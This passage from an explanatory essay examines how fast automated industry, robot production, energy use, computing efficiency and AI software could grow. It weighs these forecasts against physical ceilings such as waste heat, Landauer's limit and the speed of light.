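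(1/g)·ln(1 + g·v/s) years

With v at 3 and g at 0.7, the sector can double every year. If investors put in 10% of output each year, the whole economy takes 4.4 years to double for the first time. Investing 20% shortens this only to 3.5 years. If the sector can double only every two years, perhaps because it runs on present solar panels, the first doubling takes 7 years at the 10% rate. In Binder's fuller model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

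Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The paper examines how fast production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, with people still running the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world's entire supply of suitable reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

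Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would replace them slowly. The Second World War gives some idea of how much urgency can speed up production. American production of fighter planes had been growing by 25% a year, and then grew 2.8-fold a year.

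Later growth could be much faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each, the next three would last six months each and the three after that three months each. The series would end after six years in a finite-time singularity. Without this learning, the number of robots would keep doubling once a year. Machines that copy themselves are therefore enough for very fast exponential growth, but the growth rate rises because manufacturers gain knowledge.

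Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. They think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in number in about a day under ideal conditions and rats in six weeks. The robots could keep up that pace only until they ran short of energy or materials.

Critics of these models ask whether anyone would want so much output. One reader of Binder's first post asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that countries could use the factories for an arms race, which has no natural limit. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculations assume full automation and give the fastest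 growth the equipment would allow, while actual growth would also depend on laws, wars and what the machines' owners wanted.

### What would a Dyson sphere take?

Some people expect a superintelligent civilisation to build a Dyson sphere, a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, within a few years of automating AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult this would be. Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but they often assume enough capable workers could build anything quickly. The essay also calls the comparison with fruit flies weak, because what holds for an insect may not hold for an industrial economy.

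Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify what the AI workers can do and how many there are, and then estimate the time and resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system. Epoch's best precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky had the essential physics right, but nobody could have used his equation to work out how long the engineering would take.

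## Where do physics and the supply of discoverable facts set the ceiling?

A civilisation needs a Dyson sphere only once it has outgrown the energy available on Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts (TW), counting all fuels. Earth receives about 174,000 TW of sunlight, almost 9,000 times as much, so energy use can double 13 times before it matches that.

The table shows how long it would take to reach this level and others at three growth rates. *Limits to economic growth*, by the physicist Thomas Murphy, uses 2.3% a year because it is close to the historical trend and multiplies energy use by ten every century. Doubling every year is roughly the output growth Binder expects in a fully automated economy.

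| Level of energy use | Compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 350 times | 250 | 22 | 8 |
| Waste heat makes Earth uninhabitable | 600–1,300 times | 280–310 | 24–27 | 9–10 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000 times | 400 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10¹³ times | 1,300 | 117 | 44 |

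The first row comes from Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy*, an earlier version of Murphy's argument. Clouds, air and ground reflect 30% of the sunlight, land covers 28% of the globe, and the panels turn 20% of the light into electricity, which leaves about 7,000 TW. According to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, no solar device can be more than about 70% efficient. Panels that good would supply 3.5 times as much power. The improvement would cover another 54 years of growth in energy use at 2.3% a year, but less than two years if energy use doubled annually.

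*Energy requirements of the singularity* puts the date for using all the sunlight about a century earlier, some 300 years from now. That matches the growth of electricity, which doubled every 19.3 years. Total energy use doubled only every 44.8 years, and at that pace reaching the limit would take almost 600 years.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Murphy uses this to estimate the average surface temperature:

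T = [(S + p) / 4b]^(1/4) + 33

S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc facing the Sun. The waste heat p, measured over the same area, is now only 0.16 watts per square metre. The constant b is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the 33 degrees account for greenhouse gases. With these values, T is 288 kelvins, or 15 °C.

Under this formula, using 100 times as much energy warms Earth by 1 °C, and using 1,000 times as much warms it by almost 10 °C. The oceans reach boiling point at 13,000 times as much, after just over 400 years of 2.3% annual growth. Murphy uses this to illustrate how absurd it is to extrapolate past growth, and doesn't expect it to happen.

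Earth would become uninhabitable well before then. As it warms, more water evaporates, and the vapour traps more heat. Beyond a certain point this feedback can't stop, which is called a runaway greenhouse. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that this point comes at 10% to more than 21% extra sunlight, depending on the climate model. Waste heat would have the same effect at roughly 600 to 1,300 times today's energy use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies similar reasoning to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially.

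The heat limit applies mainly to coal, oil, nuclear power and energy beamed down from space, which all add heat that Earth would not otherwise have received. Sunlight that falls on a solar panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only to the extent that it reflects less than the ground did. An economy powered entirely by solar panels would probably run out of sunlight before it overheated the planet.

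Shading Earth would not help for long. If engineers blocked all the sunlight, waste heat could grow another six- to elevenfold before it reached the same threshold. That would take about 75 to 105 years at 2.3% growth, but only about three years if energy use doubled yearly. Abbot and Malani point out that moving power stations and factories into space would work much better, because their heat would never reach Earth.

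### Ecological damage could come first

Today, climate change is a much larger problem than waste heat. By Murphy's figures, Earth absorbs about 1 watt per square metre more than it radiates. Over the whole planet, that is 500 TW, or 25 times the heat from all the energy people use. Technology depends on farms, fresh water and a stable society, so climate change and the loss of species could stop growth while nearly all the sunlight is still unused. Murphy thinks even today's pressure on ecosystems may be enough to cause a collapse.

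This objection is strongest if growth stays slow, because the damage then has many decades to accumulate. But it doesn't set a fixed ceiling on energy use. A terawatt from coal does far more damage to the climate than a terawatt from solar panels, so how much energy people can safely use depends on what they know and what they choose to build. A fast industrial expansion could replace fossil fuels within a few years, or it could cover forests with panels and mines before anyone had time to object.

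### Can growth continue on a fixed energy supply?

Suppose energy use stops growing when half the economy depends heavily on physical resources. If the economy keeps growing tenfold every century, the physical part shrinks to 5% of the total after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy argues that this can't go on, because food and energy would become almost free even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that growth in the rest of the economy must also stop, probably well within a century.

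Murphy in effect assumes that the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else stays below 1, which fits the Swedish estimate of about 0.65. But at that value an economy could still grow a few hundred times larger without using more energy, so growth could last longer than Murphy suggests.

Abbot and Malani reach a more optimistic conclusion by breaking down past growth. From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while output per unit of energy improved by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by about 2.07% a year. With a constant population, it would grow by only 0.53% a year, and they estimate that waste heat would then take 1,500 to 2,000 years to make Earth uninhabitable. (Their formula gives about 1,300 to 1,450.) If income per person also grew no faster than efficiency, energy use wouldn't grow at all.

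They also tried a model in which a growing population produces new ideas. Depending on the parameter values they chose, waste heat either stopped growth within a few hundred years or never stopped it. Faster population growth could postpone the limit, because more people invented more ways to save energy.

Efficiency can't improve forever. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Murphy expects efficiency to improve less than tenfold in most uses of energy. Computing, the use that matters most for a Singularity, has far more room to improve.

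### The least energy a computation can use

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing one bit releases at least

k·T·ln(2)

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³) and T is the computer's absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. A colder computer needs less per erasure, but on Earth the refrigerator would use up at least as much energy as the cold saved.

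Ordinary arithmetic erases bits, and each erasure takes a minimum amount of energy. When a chip adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the answer, it loses about eight bits, because the original numbers can't be recovered from the answer. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, so they could become about three million times as efficient, though current chipmaking methods may allow only a 200-fold improvement.

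If efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, the rate in Koomey's law, chips would use up the 200-fold improvement in 12 years and reach Landauer's limit in 34, around 2059. *Energy requirements of the singularity* puts the date around 2048.

Reversible computing could further reduce the energy needed for computation, perhaps enormously, but not to zero. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, so it never has to erase its intermediate results. In principle, this removes the minimum energy requirement per operation. But the computer still needs energy to erase the errors that occur when bits flip at random, and to clear new memory before using it.

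The need to shed heat also limits how large a compact computer can be. A ball's power rises with its volume, but it can radiate heat only from its surface. A ball as dense as water that uses 15 watts per kilogram, Chaisson's figure for the human brain, could have a radius of at most about 9 centimetres if it floated in space with its surface at 27 °C. Doubling the power per kilogram halves the largest possible radius and cuts the total power to a quarter. Pumping coolant through the ball would allow a larger radius, but that limit would still shrink as the power per kilogram rose.

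### Storage and the speed of light

The Bekenstein bound, a result from the physics of black holes, limits how much information fits into an object of a given mass and size:

I ≤ 2.577 × 10⁴³ · M · R

In this bound, I is the number of bits, M the mass in kilograms and R the radius in metres. A 20-terabyte hard disk weighs about 0.7 kilograms, fits into a sphere with a radius of 9 centimetres and holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The bound allows about 10²⁸ times as many, or 93 more doublings. Sandberg calls such limits very wide because they really only exclude infinite storage.

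The speed of light limits sustained growth more tightly. The volume a civilisation can reach grows only with t³, where t is the number of years it has been expanding, so that volume grows by at most 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. The mass within reach also grows with t³, and the radius grows with t, so by the Bekenstein bound the information the civilisation can store grows at most with t⁴. Exponential growth, however slow, eventually overtakes any power of t. If energy use doubled every year, it would match the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way after 81 years, when light from Earth would have travelled only 81 light years.

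The physicist Frank Tipler described an exception, in which a collapsing universe allows infinite computation before it ends, but our universe doesn't seem to be collapsing.

### Are physical limits too distant to matter?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least 30% a year and consider it very unlikely that fundamental physics would prevent it this century. They calculate that computers on Earth could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a year, enough to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers.

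The power those workers would need depends almost entirely on chip design. At 10¹³ operations per joule, they would need about 180 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At Landauer's limit they would need about 10 TW, half of what people use today.

Erdil and Besiroglu take shortages of land and energy more seriously than the ultimate limits of physics. They note that growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era and has run into one new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is much lower, because people have built on only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, output could grow by 30% a year for 16 years before the land ran out.

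This is a good reply to the claim that physics rules out a Singularity, but it doesn't show how long one could last. Energy use that grew by 30% a year from 2040 would match all the sunlight reaching Earth by 2075. At that rate, explosive growth could happen, but physical limits would end it within a lifetime.

### Could discoveries run out?

Knowledge may have a ceiling too. In Sandberg's logistic model, it levels off at K, the total stock of useful facts. The Singularity would then be the historically brief passage from knowing almost nothing to knowing almost everything. Growing from 1% to 99% of K takes 9.2/g years, where g is the initial growth rate. This is about 300 years if g is 3%, and about 13 years at a rate that would double knowledge every year. Sandberg adds that culture and other things people value could keep growing after knowledge stops.

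Nobody knows how large K is. The basic laws of nature may be few, but people can combine existing ideas in more ways than they could ever test. Useful improvements can still run out. For example, even a perfect lamp can't give more light than its energy allows. For technologies like this, complete knowledge would mean reaching the physical limit, so the ceiling set by knowledge would be the same as the ceiling set by physics.

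Some problems stay hard for any intelligence. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Other problems have answers that take too long to find. Suppose a computer looks for a secret key by trying every possibility, and each trial erases one bit at Landauer's limit. Finding a 128-bit key would take as much energy as the world uses in 14 hours, and finding a 192-bit key would take as much as the Sun puts out in 1,500 years. Only a shortcut would make such a search much easier, and some problems don't have one.

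Greater intelligence also helps little where small errors grow quickly. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. In noughts and crosses, no amount of intelligence is enough to beat a perfect player.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can become good at solving real problems only by working on them in the world, one attempt after another. That would limit how fast knowledge grows, but not how much there is to learn.

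### How much better could AI software become?

Davidson and his coauthors tried to estimate the ceiling for AI software by comparing it with the brain. They estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and assumed in early 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, AI training would have to become 100,000 times more efficient to match the brain.

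They think software could go well beyond the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution searches blindly, and people can share what they know only through language. These and similar factors might add another 4 to 12 powers of ten, for a total of 9 to 17. At the midpoint of 13, the same chips could eventually do ten trillion times as much.

Davidson and colleagues call *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* a rough research note. In a comment on it, one co-author explains that the estimates came from asking various people to guess how large the gains would be. The co-author calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider, which would make both small and very dramatic explosions more likely.

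Tillman has a more specific doubt, which came up on a Forethought podcast. Part of the estimate rests on the Chinchilla rule, which says how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. Under this rule, the best ratio is roughly 20 words per parameter. If we treat the brain's 10¹⁴ or so connections as parameters, a person would need to read about 2 × 10¹⁵ words, far more than anyone could in a lifetime. The rule therefore implies that the brain is far too large for how little it experiences, and that an ideal one would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Researchers derived the rule from language models, and nobody has tested it on anything like that brain. If it fails there, some of the estimated room for improvement disappears.

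The ceiling may also depend on the number of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate that training became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, while companies were using more and more computing power. For training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain was only 155-fold. Past progress is therefore weak evidence of how far software could go on a fixed number of chips. But larger training runs might make new families of improvements possible, so the final ceiling could be higher than past progress suggests.

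### Which ceiling is nearer?

For AI, the table compares Davidson and colleagues' estimates with recent rates of improvement. The last column is calculated as if those rates continued until the limit. Progress would probably slow before then, so the real dates would be later.

| What could improve | Possible gain | Recent pace | Years to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ (10⁹ to 10¹⁷) | 2.5-fold a year | 33 (23 to 43) |
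| Energy efficiency of chips | 3 × 10⁶ | Doubling every 1.57 years | 34 |
| Number of chips running on Earth's energy | 3 × 10⁵ | 50% a year | 31 |

The gain in the last row combines a 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity with a 3,000-fold increase in energy for the whole economy. The more practical estimate for solar panels on land would allow only 350 times as much energy, so that limit would come about five years sooner. Collecting all the Sun's output would allow a further billion-fold increase.

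Better software and chips account for most of the room for growth on Earth, about 19 of the 24 powers of ten in Davidson and colleagues' total. But software improves much faster than the power supply has usually grown, so it could reach its limit first. If the electricity for AI grew by only 2.3% a year, it would take about 550 years to reach its limit on Earth, while software and chips would reach theirs within decades.

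Faster growth would bring all the limits closer together in time. If automated researchers sped up software progress tenfold, software would reach the central estimate of its limit in about three years. Chips and power stations that doubled every year would still take 18 years to reach their limits on Earth, and heat from any source other than sunlight could become a problem several years before that.
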